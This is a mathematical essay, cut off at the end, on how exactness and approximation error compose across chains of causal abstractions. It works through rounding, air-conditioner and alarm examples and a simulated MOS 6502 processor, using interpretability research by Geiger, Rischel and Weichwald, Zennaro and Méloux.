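When a value merge fails because it coarsens a cause, a later step can sometimes repair the failure. Suppose X can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Y = X. A modeller halves X and rounds down, but leaves Y unchanged. Setting X to 0 and setting X to 1 both translate into "set X to 0", although they lead to different values of Y. No exact model of this link exists, so the modeller uses the approximation Y = 2X. A second modeller then halves Y as well, which gives a final model where X and Y are each 0 or 1, and Y = X.

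The table compares the translated states of the original model with the states that the two simpler models give:

| Original intervention | Translation with only X halved | Middle model | Translation with both halved | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set X to 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set X to 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
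| Set X to 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The middle model is wrong when someone sets X to 1 or 3, but the final model is right for every intervention on X and for interventions on Y. The abstract invariance condition accounts for this because it compares results only after translating them. The results 0 and 1 for Y count as different when only X is coarse, but as the same when Y is coarse too, so the condition holds for the composite even though it fails for the link.

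Halving Y first would have avoided the failed link. The halved Y is 0 if X is 0 or 1, and 1 if X is 2 or 3, so this step is exact. One can then halve X without a problem. Either order gives the same combined alignment as halving both variables at once, which is how Geiger and colleagues define a value merge. More generally, if a value merge is exact as a whole in a model without loops, one can split it into exact steps by coarsening effects before their causes, because everything that depends on a cause is then coarse enough before the cause itself is coarsened.

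The repair depends on which errors the middle model makes. The approximation Y = 2X works because it only fails to distinguish 1 from 0 and 3 from 2, and halving removes those differences. An error that crosses a threshold can remain after the next step or even grow. If the middle model had used Y = X instead, setting the original X to 2 would have given Y = 1 in the middle model and 0 after halving, but the correct final value is 1.

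If the last link in a chain fails and all the earlier links are exact, the composite fails too, as in the maximum network. But adding a step that drops Y\* from the final model leaves only the inputs and an output that equals their maximum. This new composite is exact for all interventions on the inputs and the output, even though the chain still contains the failed value merge. All three hidden units are now in the leftover group, so the model no longer explains how the network finds the larger number.

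The composite may therefore still be exact when a link fails, but this has to be tested directly because it can't be inferred through the middle model. In the halving example, the final model is right about Y only at the coarse level, and anyone who uses the middle model's finer values will still make mistakes.

### Cycles that a later merge removes

Merging variables in the middle of a chain can also create a causal loop that the original model didn't have. Suppose A is 0 unless someone sets it, B = A + 1 and C = 2B. If a modeller merges A and C into one variable D, then B depends on D, because B is computed from A. But D also depends on B, because D includes C.

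Loops matter because they can leave a model's equations with no solution or with several. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is at most 5, no pair of values satisfies both rules. If Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, both (6, true) and (0, false) satisfy them.

Merging A and C is harmless in this respect because it only regroups the equations, which leaves their solutions unchanged. Without an intervention, D is (0, 2) and B is 1. Setting B to 5 changes D to (0, 10), and setting D to (3, 7) changes B to 4. The original model gives the same values each time. The only loss is that neither A nor C can be set alone. Merging B and D next leaves a single variable with the value (0, 1, 2) and removes the loop.

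Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction generally creates loops, even when the original model has none. Their chain of models for bubble sort leads to a model with loops, in which every sorted list satisfies the equations.

Other frameworks rule out such models. Xia and Bareinboim accept a grouping only if no variable outside a group lies on a causal path between two of its members. This excludes grouping A with C, because B lies between them, but permits grouping all three. Lorenz and Tull also work only with causal models that have no loops. In both frameworks, the chain through D has no valid middle model, although the direct step from the original model to the single variable is allowed. Merging A with B first and then adding C gives the same final model without creating a loop.

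## Two air conditioners: when small errors add up and when they explode

When the links of a chain are only approximately right, the composite's error should ideally be no larger than the sum of the links' errors. Whether this holds depends on the error measure. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the composite's error can be far larger than the sum under a very common measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and prove that it never exceeds the sum under another. Their example is a room with two air conditioners.

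### Removing one influence at a time

The model has three variables. A1 and A2 are the settings of the two units, and T is the temperature of the room, each a whole number from 1 to 100. Unless someone intervenes, every setting is equally likely and the two settings are independent. The temperature is random, with a distribution that depends on the settings:

- If both units are at 100, the probability of T = n is proportional to 1/n².
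- If A1 is at 100 and A2 is not, it is proportional to 1/n³.
- If A1 is not at 100, it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ.

The most likely temperature is 1 in all three cases, but higher temperatures become rare at very different speeds.

The first simplification removes the influence of A2 on the temperature. The middle model must give T a single distribution when A1 is at 100, whatever the value of A2, and Rischel and Weichwald choose the one that is right when nobody intervenes on A2. Since A2 is at 100 in one case out of a hundred, this is a mixture of 1% of the 1/n² distribution and 99% of the 1/n³ distribution. The second simplification removes the influence of A1 in the same way. The final model therefore always gives T the same distribution, made up of 1% of that mixture and 99% of the 1/100ⁿ distribution. All three models have the same variables with the same values, so the value maps change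 nothing.

If someone now sets both units to 100, the models predict the following:

| Model | T = 1 | T above 1 | T at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.2% | 38.8% | 12.9% |
| Middle | 83.0% | 17.0% | 2.1% |
| Final | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.02% |

Rischel and Weichwald report the final model's probability of a temperature above 1 as 0.01%, but their formulas give 1.16%. They may have added a percent sign to the proportion 0.01 without converting it.

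The KL divergence of a distribution q from a reference distribution p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(n) ln(p(n)/q(n)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes n. It is 0 if the distributions are equal, and grows as q gives too little probability to things that are likely under p. From the original model to the middle one it is 0.22, and from the middle model to the final one it is 0.39. From the original model to the final one it is 1.52, about two and a half times the sum of 0.61.

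### Where the extra error comes from

The divergence of the composite splits exactly into two parts:

D(original‖final) = D(original‖middle) + Σ original(n) ln(middle(n)/final(n)).

In numbers, this is 1.52 = 0.22 + 1.30. The 1.30 is an average of the same logarithms as the second link's 0.39, but weighted by the original model's probabilities instead of the middle model's.

The difference comes mostly from the high temperatures. For temperatures of 5 or more, the middle model's probabilities are 100 times those of the final model, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The middle model gives these temperatures a total probability of only 2.1%, so they contribute 0.10 to the second link's divergence. In the original model their probability is 12.9%, and they contribute 0.60. The second link's divergence is small because the temperatures at which the final model fails are already rare in the middle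 model.

The gap can be much wider even with only two outcomes. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% in the original model, 0.01% in the middle model and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the final one. The divergence is then 0.04 for the first link, 0.10 for the second and 9.9 for the composite.

Rischel and Weichwald prove that three distributions on a finite set can make the composite's divergence arbitrarily large while both links' divergences are arbitrarily small. Their proof starts with distributions over all positive whole numbers x, with probabilities proportional to 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2ˣ. The logarithm of the ratio between the last two grows roughly in proportion to x. The average of x is finite under the 1/x³ distribution but infinite under the 1/x² distribution, so both links have finite divergences and the composite has an infinite one. Blending the two outer distributions with the middle one makes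 the links' divergences as small as desired and leaves the composite's infinite. Cutting off the range of x then makes the composite's divergence finite, but it grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

How much this matters depends on how the model is used. In the example with two outcomes, no two models differ by more than one percentage point on the probability of any event, and the divergence is huge only because one model treats a rare event as practically impossible. The air conditioner models also disagree about ordinary events: the probability of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model and 1% in the final one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) lists two later error measures for causal abstraction that still use KL divergence. For those measures, small errors on every link do not limit the composite's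 error.

### The Jensen-Shannon distance

Rischel and Weichwald replace KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compare p and q, one first takes their average, m = (p + q)/2, and then computes

d(p, q) = √(½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)).

Since m is at least half of p everywhere, p/m never exceeds 2, and neither does q/m. Each logarithm is therefore at most ln 2, and the distance is at most √(ln 2), or about 0.83.

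Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether to draw an outcome from p or from q. The quantity under the root is the amount of information that the outcome gives about the flip. It is zero if p and q are equal and largest if they have no outcomes in common.

For the air conditioners, the links have distances of 0.20 and 0.22, and the composite has a distance of 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. Without the square root, the links would have values of 0.040 and 0.046, and the composite would have 0.139, which is again more than the sum, 0.086.

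### Worst-case error and why it adds up

Turning this distance into an abstraction error requires a rule for matching interventions between the models. Rischel and Weichwald use an intervention kernel, which goes in the opposite direction from ω and maps each high-level intervention to a corresponding low-level one, possibly chosen at random. For example, it could map "set total cholesterol to 6" to one particular diet or to a random choice among several. The random choice leads to a larger error if the diets have very different effects.

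The transformation error compares two distributions over high-level states for each high-level intervention. The first is the high-level model's prediction. The second comes from picking a low-level intervention with the kernel, running the low-level model and translating its state with the value map. The error is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions over all high-level interventions. Setting both air conditioners to 100 is a worst case for each link and for the composite, so 0.20, 0.22 and 0.37 are also their transformation errors.

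Let e1 be the error of the link from the low-level to the middle model, and e2 the error of the link from the middle to the final model. For any intervention j on the final model, consider three distributions over its states:

- P_final is what the final model gives under j.
- P_middle results from picking a middle intervention for j, running the middle model and translating its state with τ2.
- P_low results from picking a middle intervention for j, picking a low-level intervention for that one, running the low-level model and translating its state with τ1 and then τ2.

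By the definition of e2, the distance between P_final and P_middle is at most e2.

P_middle and P_low both start with the same random choice of a middle intervention and both end by applying τ2. In between, P_middle uses the middle model and P_low uses the translated low-level model, and their results are at most e1 apart for each middle intervention. The shared steps cannot increase this distance. Applying τ2 can only remove information about which model produced an outcome. The random choice can't increase the distance either, because the results would be at most e1 apart even to an observer who knew which middle intervention was chosen. So P_middle and P_low are at most e1 apart.

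The direct distance between two distributions is never larger than a detour through a third, so

d(P_final, P_low) ≤ d(P_final, P_middle) + d(P_middle, P_low) ≤ e2 + e1.

This holds for every j, so the composite's error is at most e1 + e2. Repeating the argument for a longer chain shows that its error is at most the sum of all the links' errors.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, in its last line, and the fact that further processing never increases the distance. KL divergence has the second property but not the first. Any other distance with both properties would also work, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the air conditioners, the event with the largest difference is a temperature above 1. Its probability falls by 21.8 percentage points in the first link and 15.9 in the second. The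 composite's error is 37.7 points, exactly the sum, so no limit that holds in every case can be lower than the sum.

The composite can do better than the limit. In the previous section's halving example, it was exact even though a link had failed. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives a simpler case, in which the middle model has a wrong mechanism and the final model restores the original one.

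Rischel and Weichwald also apply the bound to the step from reality to the first model. They describe a game in which one player picks an intervention and flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real system or simulate it in the model. The other player sees the result and bets on whether it was real. The best expected score measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model and reality. If experiments show that a model is within ε of reality, and a simpler model is within e of that model, then the simpler model is within ε + e of reality without further experiments. This assumes that people carry out the simpler model's interventions as the kernel specifies.

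### When error is a distance between activations

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores how far apart two values are, which is a serious drawback for neural networks, since most are deterministic once the input is fixed. If each intervention leads to a single state, the distance between the predicted and actual states is 0 when they agree and 0.83 when they differ, whether an activation is off by 0.001 or by 1,000. A link that is wrong for a single intervention therefore has the largest possible worst-case error, which makes the additive bound useless. Two ways to avoid this are to average the error over interventions, as in the next section, or to use a distance that measures how far apart the states are.

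Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern take this second approach in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). They assume that each model has a distance defined between its states. The error is then the largest distance between the high-level model's state and the translated low-level state, over all allowed interventions and background conditions. They leave the choice of distance to the user, since one researcher may care about errors in a person's height and another about errors in gender. Rischel and Weichwald object that a modeller who has just invented some high-level variables would have to decide how important each one is before testing the abstraction. They also argue that a modeller who knows what the model is for could simply test how well it does that job.

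In a chain, distances between states raise a further problem, because a value map can stretch them. Suppose that the middle model's state differs from the translated low-level state by at most e1, and that τ2 never increases a distance by more than a factor K. After τ2, the two states differ by at most K e1. The final model adds an error of its own of at most e2, so the composite's error is at most

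e2 + K e1.

Each later value map stretches all the errors before it. If link i has error eᵢ and its value map has stretch factor Kᵢ, a chain of n links has an error of at most

eₙ + Kₙ eₙ₋₁ + Kₙ Kₙ₋₁ eₙ₋₂ + … + Kₙ Kₙ₋₁ ⋯ K₂ e₁.

K₁ doesn't appear because there is no earlier error for the first value map to stretch. With five links that each have an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.05 if every stretch factor is 1, but 1.21 if every factor is 3. If every factor is ½, the limit stays below 0.02 however long the chain is.

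The stretch factor K depends on how one measures distance in each model. For a value map that adds up 100 activations, K is 100 if the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one activation, since 100 errors of 0.01 in the same direction make the sum wrong by 1. With Euclidean distance, K is only 10, but the same errors amount to a distance of 0.1, so the sum is still wrong by 1. Replacing the sum with the average lowers K to 1 for the first distance and 0.1 for the second. Even a map that leaves every value unchanged has K = 2 if two values that are 1 apart in the middle model count as 2 apart in the final one. Rischel and Weichwald mention that allowing only maps with a stretch factor of at most 1 recovers the simple sum of errors.

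Many of the value maps that make a network readable have no stretch factor. Suppose τ2 turns an activation into "on" if it is at least 0.5 and "off" otherwise, and the distance between on and off is 1. It maps 0.49 to off and 0.51 to on, so a distance of 0.02 becomes 1, which is 50 times larger. For 0.499 and 0.501 the factor is 500, and it grows without limit as the two activations approach 0.5 from opposite sides. No finite K works for every pair of activations, so the formula gives no limit on the composite's error.

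A threshold can also remove errors. If the middle model's activation always stays more than e1 away from the threshold of 0.5, the translated low-level activation must lie on the same side of it. The first link's error then disappears, and the composite's error is at most e2. For a chain that contains a threshold, knowing how close the activations come to it is therefore more useful than knowing their average error.

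### Approximating first or abstracting first

Beckers and colleagues study the special case where one step is an approximation, which keeps the variables but changes the mechanisms, and the other is an exact abstraction. In their ideal gas law example, treating particle collisions as frictionless and elastic is an approximation, and replacing the particles' kinetic energy with temperature is an abstraction.

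If one abstracts exactly and then replaces the high-level model with an approximation that is off by at most α, the composite is also off by at most α. If one approximates the low-level model to within α and then abstracts exactly, the composite may be off by kα. Both results match the formula above with one of its two errors set to zero. Abstracting first is not always better, because a value map that averages many activations has a small stretch factor and can shrink an earlier error considerably. The two αs are also not comparable, since one is measured in high-level values and the other in activations.

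Their k differs slightly from K because it compares only the pairs of states that the two low-level models reach under the same intervention and background conditions. They consider only models with finitely many states, so k is finite even for a threshold, but the resulting limit may be useless. Suppose an activation is 0.49 in one model and 0.51 in the other under one intervention, and 0.1 and 0.4 under a second intervention. With a threshold at 0.5, the first pair gives k = 50 and the second gives α = 0.3. The limit is then 50 × 0.3 = 15, although on and off are only 1 apart.

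Beckers and colleagues show that not every approximate abstraction splits into an approximation and an exact abstraction. But if each high-level variable stands for its own group of low-level variables, the high-level model is always an exact abstraction of some model with the original low-level variables and new mechanisms. Their theorem doesn't limit how much this model's behaviour may differ from the original's, so it doesn't establish that the approximation was good.

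Abstracting first may be impossible even then, because merging variables can create a loop, as it did with A and C in the previous section. Beckers and colleagues consider only models without loops, so in that case there is no exact high-level model to approximate.

### Four errors for the same abstraction

Zennaro and colleagues measure errors with the Jensen-Shannon distance, but point out that a small error may come from a model that carries no information. They compare two simplifications of a model of smoking and lung cancer. One keeps both variables and has an error of 0.385. The other has an error of 0 because it has only one variable with one possible value, and so predicts nothing.

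They therefore add measures that also translate downwards. Several low-level values may correspond to the same high-level value, and the downward map spreads the probability evenly over them. Each of the four measures compares two routes with the same start and end:

| Measure | One route | Other route | Composite at most the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Run the low-level model, translate up | Translate up, run the high-level model | Yes |
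| Interventional information loss | Run the low-level model | Translate up, run the high-level model, spread down | No |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Run the high-level model | Spread down, run the low-level model, translate up | No |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | Run the high-level model, spread down | Spread down, run the low-level model | No |

Zennaro and colleagues state that the triangle inequality holds for all four. For interventional consistency, their proof is essentially the one above. For the other three, they assume that spreading probability down one link at a time gives the same result as spreading it down the whole chain at once. This is false if a link merges groups of different sizes.

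For a counterexample, let X be 1, 2 or 3, and let Y be on only if X is 1. The first link merges 2 and 3, and the second merges everything into one value. Going down one link at a time gives 1 a probability of one half and the merged group the other half, so 2 and 3 get a quarter each. If Y is on half the time in the final model, both superresolution measures give an error of 0 for each link. But the composite's downward map gives each value of X a probability of one third, so Y is on a third of the time, and the composite has an error of 0.12 on both measures.

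Information loss fails for the same reason when the merged variable is an effect. If Y takes three values with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and the links merge them in the same way, each link has zero information loss. Spreading the final value evenly over all three gives each a probability of ⅓, and the error is again 0.12.

All four measures satisfy the inequality if the modeller keeps each link's downward map and applies the maps in sequence, instead of computing a new map for the composite. Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernels work this way and also let the modeller choose a more realistic distribution than an even one. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the even distribution may be physically meaningless.

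The overall error is the largest error over a chosen list of pairs, each with some variables to set and some to observe. A modeller can shorten the list, for instance by testing only the direct causes of each variable. The additive bound then holds only if the first link was tested on every pair in the middle model that corresponds to a pair in the final model.

Testing only direct causes is risky even for a single link, because the errors on individual arrows inside a model don't add up to the error along a path. Zennaro and colleagues show that an abstraction can be exact for the effect of X on Y and for the effect of Y on Z, but not for the effect of X on Z. For example, let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 if X and Y are equal. Setting Y leaves X random, so Z is 1 half the time. A simpler model in which Y copies X and Z is a separate coin flip gets both effects right. But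 setting X in the original model also sets Y to the same value, so Z is always 1, while in the simpler model Z is still 1 half the time.

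## Adding rounded numbers: average error and the interventions each link was tested on

Because a single failed intervention can raise the worst-case error to its maximum, many researchers average the error over interventions instead. Average errors can also add up along a chain, but only if researchers test each link on interventions in the proportions that the earlier links produce. Otherwise, an exact link and a link with an average error of 0.10 can combine into a model that is wrong for 91% of interventions.

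### Why researchers average

Finding the worst-case error requires trying every intervention. A network with 10,000 possible inputs has 100 million pairs of base and source inputs, and the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The average error is much easier to estimate. If every error lies between 0 and 1, the average over 400 random interventions has a standard error of at most 0.025, however many interventions exist.

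Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, list earlier worst-case and average measures and combine the two approaches. Their measure takes the worst case over a range of possible distributions for the models' noise, but averages over interventions "for computational practicality". Méloux and colleagues also average, because sampling is easier.

But an average error can hide rare failures. If a simple model fails on 1% of interventions, it takes 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Méloux and colleagues point out that the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the share of failures, regardless of the network's size. An average error of 0.01 is also ambiguous, since the model may be completely wrong for 1% of interventions or slightly wrong for all of them. Only an average error of zero is nearly as informative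 as the worst-case error. Felekis and colleagues prove that the model is then exact for all interventions, except perhaps for a set that the test has zero probability of drawing.

### Three free choices

Geiger and colleagues object that exact transformation is all-or-nothing, whereas people who explain networks need degrees of faithfulness. Their general definition of an approximate transformation leaves three choices to the modeller:

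- a function Sim, which compares two states of the simple model and returns a number
- a probability distribution P over the interventions that ω covers
- a statistic S, such as the mean or the maximum, which summarises the results

The degree of approximation is then

S of Sim(τ(solution of the detailed model under i), solution of the simple model under ω(i)), with i drawn from P.

Sim compares the two sides of the equation for an exact transformation. For models with inputs, Geiger and colleagues suggest using only interventions that set every input, so that the inputs' default values don't affect the result. The definition covers both interchange intervention accuracy and the maximum distance that Beckers and colleagues use.

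It is also unclear whether a high number is good. Geiger and colleagues count a model as an approximate abstraction if its number is above a cutoff, which makes sense when Sim measures agreement. But they describe Sim as a distance, and in their example it is a difference between two sums, so higher numbers are worse.

A definition this broad can't guarantee anything about chains. Suppose S is the median, and two links each fail on a different 30% of interventions. Both links have a median error of 0, but the composite may fail on 60% of interventions, which puts its median error above 0. If S instead uses squared differences, two links that are each off by 1 in the same direction have a squared error of 1 each, but the composite is off by 2 and has a squared error of 4.

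The choice of interventions matters even for a single link. In a simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, a laboratory has a small model that predicts the probability of lung cancer in three environments as 44.5%, 55.5% and 65.5%. The laboratory looks for the value maps that best connect this model to a more detailed one. When it minimises the largest error over all causal effects, the detailed model gives 19.4%, 27.1% and 43.8%. When it considers only the effects of direct causes, the detailed model gives 56.3%, 73.0% and 80.7%. These figures are closer to the small model's predictions because the first set of maps was a compromise across a larger set of interventions.

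### Rounding to tens, then to hundreds

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two whole numbers, Y = X1 + X2, and a simpler model that adds only multiples of 10. The value map rounds each number down to a multiple of 10. They write this as "%10", which usually means the remainder after division by 10, but only rounding down fits the simpler model. The interventions set both inputs, Sim is the absolute difference between the two sums, and S is the mean.

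Their inputs have no upper limit, but no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many numbers. So suppose that each input is drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. To make a chain, we can add a final model that rounds the middle model's numbers down to hundreds. Here are some cases:

| Inputs | Original sum | Middle sum | Final sum | First link's error | Second link's error | Composite's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
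| 123 and 456 | 579 | 570 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 127 and 458 | 585 | 570 | 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 163 and 472 | 635 | 630 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 147 and 458 | 605 | 590 | 500 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 167 and 458 | 625 | 610 | 500 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The first link makes an error of 10 whenever adding the last digits produces a carry. If the first number ends in *d*, then *d* of the ten possible last digits of the second number produce a carry. So 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of digits produce a carry, and the average error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, as Geiger and colleagues report.

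The second link makes an error of 100 whenever the tens digits produce a carry. This also happens 45% of the time, so its average error is 45. The composite makes an error of 100 whenever the last two digits of the inputs add up to at least 100. This happens for 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 of the 10,000 pairs, so its average error is 49.5, exactly the sum of 4.5 and 45.

The average errors add exactly for two reasons. First, the errors never cancel, because rounding down before adding can only make a sum too small. Second, rounding to hundreds leaves the first link's average error at 4.5, because it increases one in ten of that link's errors from 10 to 100 and removes the rest. An error grows only when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 147 and 458, because only then does the missing carry reach the hundreds.

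This balance depends on the inputs. Suppose the first number always lies between 50 and 59 and the second between 40 and 49. The first link still has an average error of 4.5. The middle model computes 50 + 40 = 90, which rounds down to 0, and the final model computes 0 + 0 = 0, so the second link has no error. In 45% of cases, the original sum is at least 100 and rounds down to 100, while the final model always gives 0. The composite's average error is therefore 45, ten times the sum of the links' errors. This is the largest it can be given the links' errors, because rounding multiples of 10 down to hundreds has a stretch factor of 10.

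Squared errors do not add, even with the original inputs. The mean squared errors of the first and second links are 45 and 4,500, which sum to 4,545, but the composite has a mean squared error of 4,950.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues fix some of these choices in their Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). For a matching pair of interventions, they run both models, translate the detailed model's result and measure its distance from the simple model's result. The CAE summarises these distances over random interventions and background conditions. All their experiments use the mean as the summary.

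There are two ways to draw the interventions. The bottom-up version draws a low-level intervention and translates it upwards. The top-down version draws a high-level intervention and then randomly picks one of the low-level interventions that correspond to it. Both versions give zero error for the same models, but otherwise their errors can differ.

Even the top-down version differs from the error that Rischel and Weichwald use, because it compares each low-level intervention separately. In the cholesterol example, the two diets that bring the total to 6 lead to risks of 2 and 0. Suppose the high-level model predicts each risk with a probability of one half. If both diets are equally likely, Rischel and Weichwald mix the two results before comparing them with the prediction, so they find no error. The CAE compares the prediction with each diet's result separately, so with total variation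 as the distance, the error is 0.5 for each diet and 0.5 on average.

The CAE can also test the variables that an explanation drops. In some runs, the experimenter overwrites these variables with random values and changes nothing in the high-level model, so the error rises if they matter. The network that computes a maximum would fail this test after Y3 is marginalized, because changing Y3 changes the output.

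### When average errors add up

Méloux and colleagues prove that the composite's CAE is at most the sum of the links' CAEs if the distance is total variation and the interventions match from one link to the next. For deterministic models, total variation is 0 if two results are the same and 1 if they differ, so the CAE is the share of interventions on which the models' results differ.

The proof for the bottom-up version works like the one for worst-case error, but starts with a random low-level intervention i, which becomes ω1(i) in the middle model and ω2(ω1(i)) in the final one. Let P_low, P_middle and P_final be the distributions that the three models give under these interventions, all translated into the final model's variables. By the triangle inequality,

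TV(P_final, P_low) ≤ TV(P_final, P_middle) + TV(P_middle, P_low).

Translating with τ2 can't increase total variation, so the last term is at most the first link's error for i. Averaged over i, it is at most e1, the first link's CAE.

The other term on the right is the second link's error for the intervention ω1(i). Its average is e2, the second link's CAE, if the test of that link drew each middle intervention as often as the first link delivers it. This is the assumption that Méloux and colleagues make for the bottom-up version. It gives

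composite's CAE ≤ e1 + e2.

The top-down version draws interventions in the opposite direction, so the interventions drawn downward through the second link must match those used to test the first link. Drawing a low-level intervention through the middle model must also give the same distribution as drawing it directly from the final model.

Méloux and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that every test draws uniformly and each value map merges the same number of values into each new value. The rounding example meets it, because ten numbers round down to each multiple of 10 and ten multiples of 10 round down to each multiple of 100. In total variation, each link has an error of 0.45 and the composite has an error of 0.495, well below the limit of 0.90.

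They also show that if the first link has no error, the composite's error equals e2 exactly. The middle model and the translated low-level model then agree, so comparing the final model with either gives the same distance. If only the second link is exact, the composite's error can be smaller than e1, because the second link's value map can erase the first link's errors. In the earlier example where a modeller halved X and then Y, the middle model was wrong for two of the four settings of X. If each setting is equally likely, e1 is 0.5, while e2 and the composite's error are both 0.

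For KL divergence, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, Méloux and colleagues derive a weaker limit. They split the divergence of the composite into three parts:

D(P_final‖P_low) = D(P_final‖P_middle) + D(P_middle‖P_low) + Σ (P_final − P_middle) ln(P_middle/P_low).

If the logarithm never exceeds some number α in size, the sum at the end is at most 2α TV(P_final, P_middle). Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. After averaging, the composite's error is therefore at most

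e1 + e2 + α√(2e2).

Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that links with small errors form a chain with a small error holds in the limit, if α stays fixed while the links' errors shrink, but the extra term can be large in practice. If both links have errors of 0.01 and α is 1, which means the probabilities under the middle and low-level models differ by at most a factor of about 2.7, the extra term is 0.14, seven times the sum of the links' errors. For deterministic models, no finite α exists if the translated results ever differ.

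### An alarm that always sounds

The assumption about matching interventions is easy to break, because the natural way to test each link is uniformly over its own interventions. Suppose a sensor reads a temperature from 0 to 99 degrees, and an alarm sounds if the reading is above 90. The middle model's temperature variable records only how many degrees the reading is above 90, from 0 (for any reading of 90 or below) to 9, and its alarm sounds if this number is above 0. This link is exact for every intervention on the temperature. The final model keeps the same temperature variable, but its alarm always sounds.

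A uniform test of the second link uses each of the ten middle values equally often. The final model is wrong only for 0, so the link's error is 0.10. But 91 of the 100 original temperatures become 0 in the middle model, and the other nine become 1 to 9. If every original temperature is equally likely, the composite's error is 0.91, although the links' errors add up to only 0.10.

Both measurements are correct. The second link fails on one in ten middle interventions, but that one intervention accounts for almost everything the original system does. The claim that an exact first link makes the composite's error equal to e2 rests on the same assumption, so it doesn't apply either. If the test of the second link had used 0 in 91% of cases, e2 would also have been 0.91.

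The top-down version of the CAE gives the composite an error of only 0.10, compared with 0.91 for the other version. The top-down version first draws one of the ten final values and then a matching temperature, so it uses temperatures of 90 or below in just 10% of cases. A user who expects all temperatures equally often should rely on the 0.91.

A mismatch can also make a chain look less accurate than it is. If the final model were wrong only when the temperature is 9 degrees above 90, the uniform test would again give the second link an error of 0.10, but the composite would be wrong for only one temperature in a hundred.

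### Correcting for a mismatched test

We can repair the additive limit if we know how far the two distributions differ. Let p(j) be the probability with which the first link delivers the middle intervention j, let q(j) be the probability with which the test of the second link uses it, and let e2(j) be the second link's error for j. The proof above shows, without any assumption about the test, that the composite's error is at most

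e1 + Σ p(j) e2(j).

Let k be the largest value of p(j)/q(j). Then p(j) is at most k q(j) for every j, and since Σ q(j) e2(j) is e2, the composite's error is at most

e1 + k e2.

In the alarm example, the ratio is largest for the value 0, where it is 0.91/0.10 = 9.1. The limit is 0 + 9.1 × 0.10 = 0.91, which equals the composite's error. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, k is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the distributions are the same.

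If the test of the second link never uses an intervention that the first link delivers, k is infinite. When errors can't exceed 1, another limit still works:

e1 + e2 + TV(p, q).

It holds because moving from q to p shifts a share TV(p, q) of the probability, and each shifted part can add at most its full weight to the error. If the first link delivers untested interventions 2% of the time and p and q otherwise have the same proportions, the shift adds only 0.02 to the limit. For the alarm, TV(p, q) is 0.81, so the limit is again 0.91.

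A modeller who has kept the individual errors e2(j) can do better by reweighting them with p(j). An even simpler method is to draw low-level interventions, translate them with ω1 and test the second link on the results. The measure Felekis and colleagues propose doesn't replace this step, because it allows for changes in the noise but averages over a fixed distribution of interventions.

The first link needs a similar correction if people use the final model for interventions other than those used to test this link. Its error e1 is then multiplied by the largest ratio of an intervention's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. In the earlier example of the miswired lamp, the researcher tested the first link only by turning the dial, but somebody then used the chain to predict the effect of changing the gauge. The test never included that intervention, so the ratio is infinite and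 the perfect score on the dial tests puts no limit on the error.

In longer chains, the factors can multiply. Suppose each link's test delivers interventions to the next link, and kᵢ is the largest ratio between how often an intervention arrives at link i in this way and how often the test of link i uses it. The composite's error for a chain of n links is then at most

e1 + k₂ e2 + k₂ k₃ e3 + … + k₂ k₃ ⋯ kₙ eₙ.

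With five links that each have an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.05 if all the tests match and 0.13 if every ratio is 1.5. Mismatched tests enlarge the errors of late links, unlike stretched distances, which enlarge those of early ones.

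## A processor described at three levels: a chain with every step measured

Checking the additive limit in practice requires measuring the error of each of the two links and the error of the composite. Méloux and colleagues make all three measurements for the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that they describe at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. The processor is one of ten simulated systems in their benchmark, all with well-established explanations. They also deliberately break each system or its explanation to test which error measures detect the damage.

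### Three simulators of one chip

The 6502 is a popular test case for methods of explanation because people know exactly how it works. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties.

The transistor simulator treats every transistor as a switch and follows the layout of the real chip. The gate simulator simulates logic gates, including those that decode instructions. The instruction-set simulator contains only the rules for what each instruction does to the registers, the chip's small internal stores for numbers. For example, "load 200" puts 200 into a register called the accumulator.

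Méloux and colleagues compare transistors with gates, gates with the instruction set, and transistors directly with the instruction set. Each comparison uses 100 runs of 200 samples. The tests use single instructions, so they don't show whether errors build up over a whole program.

### A stuck bit

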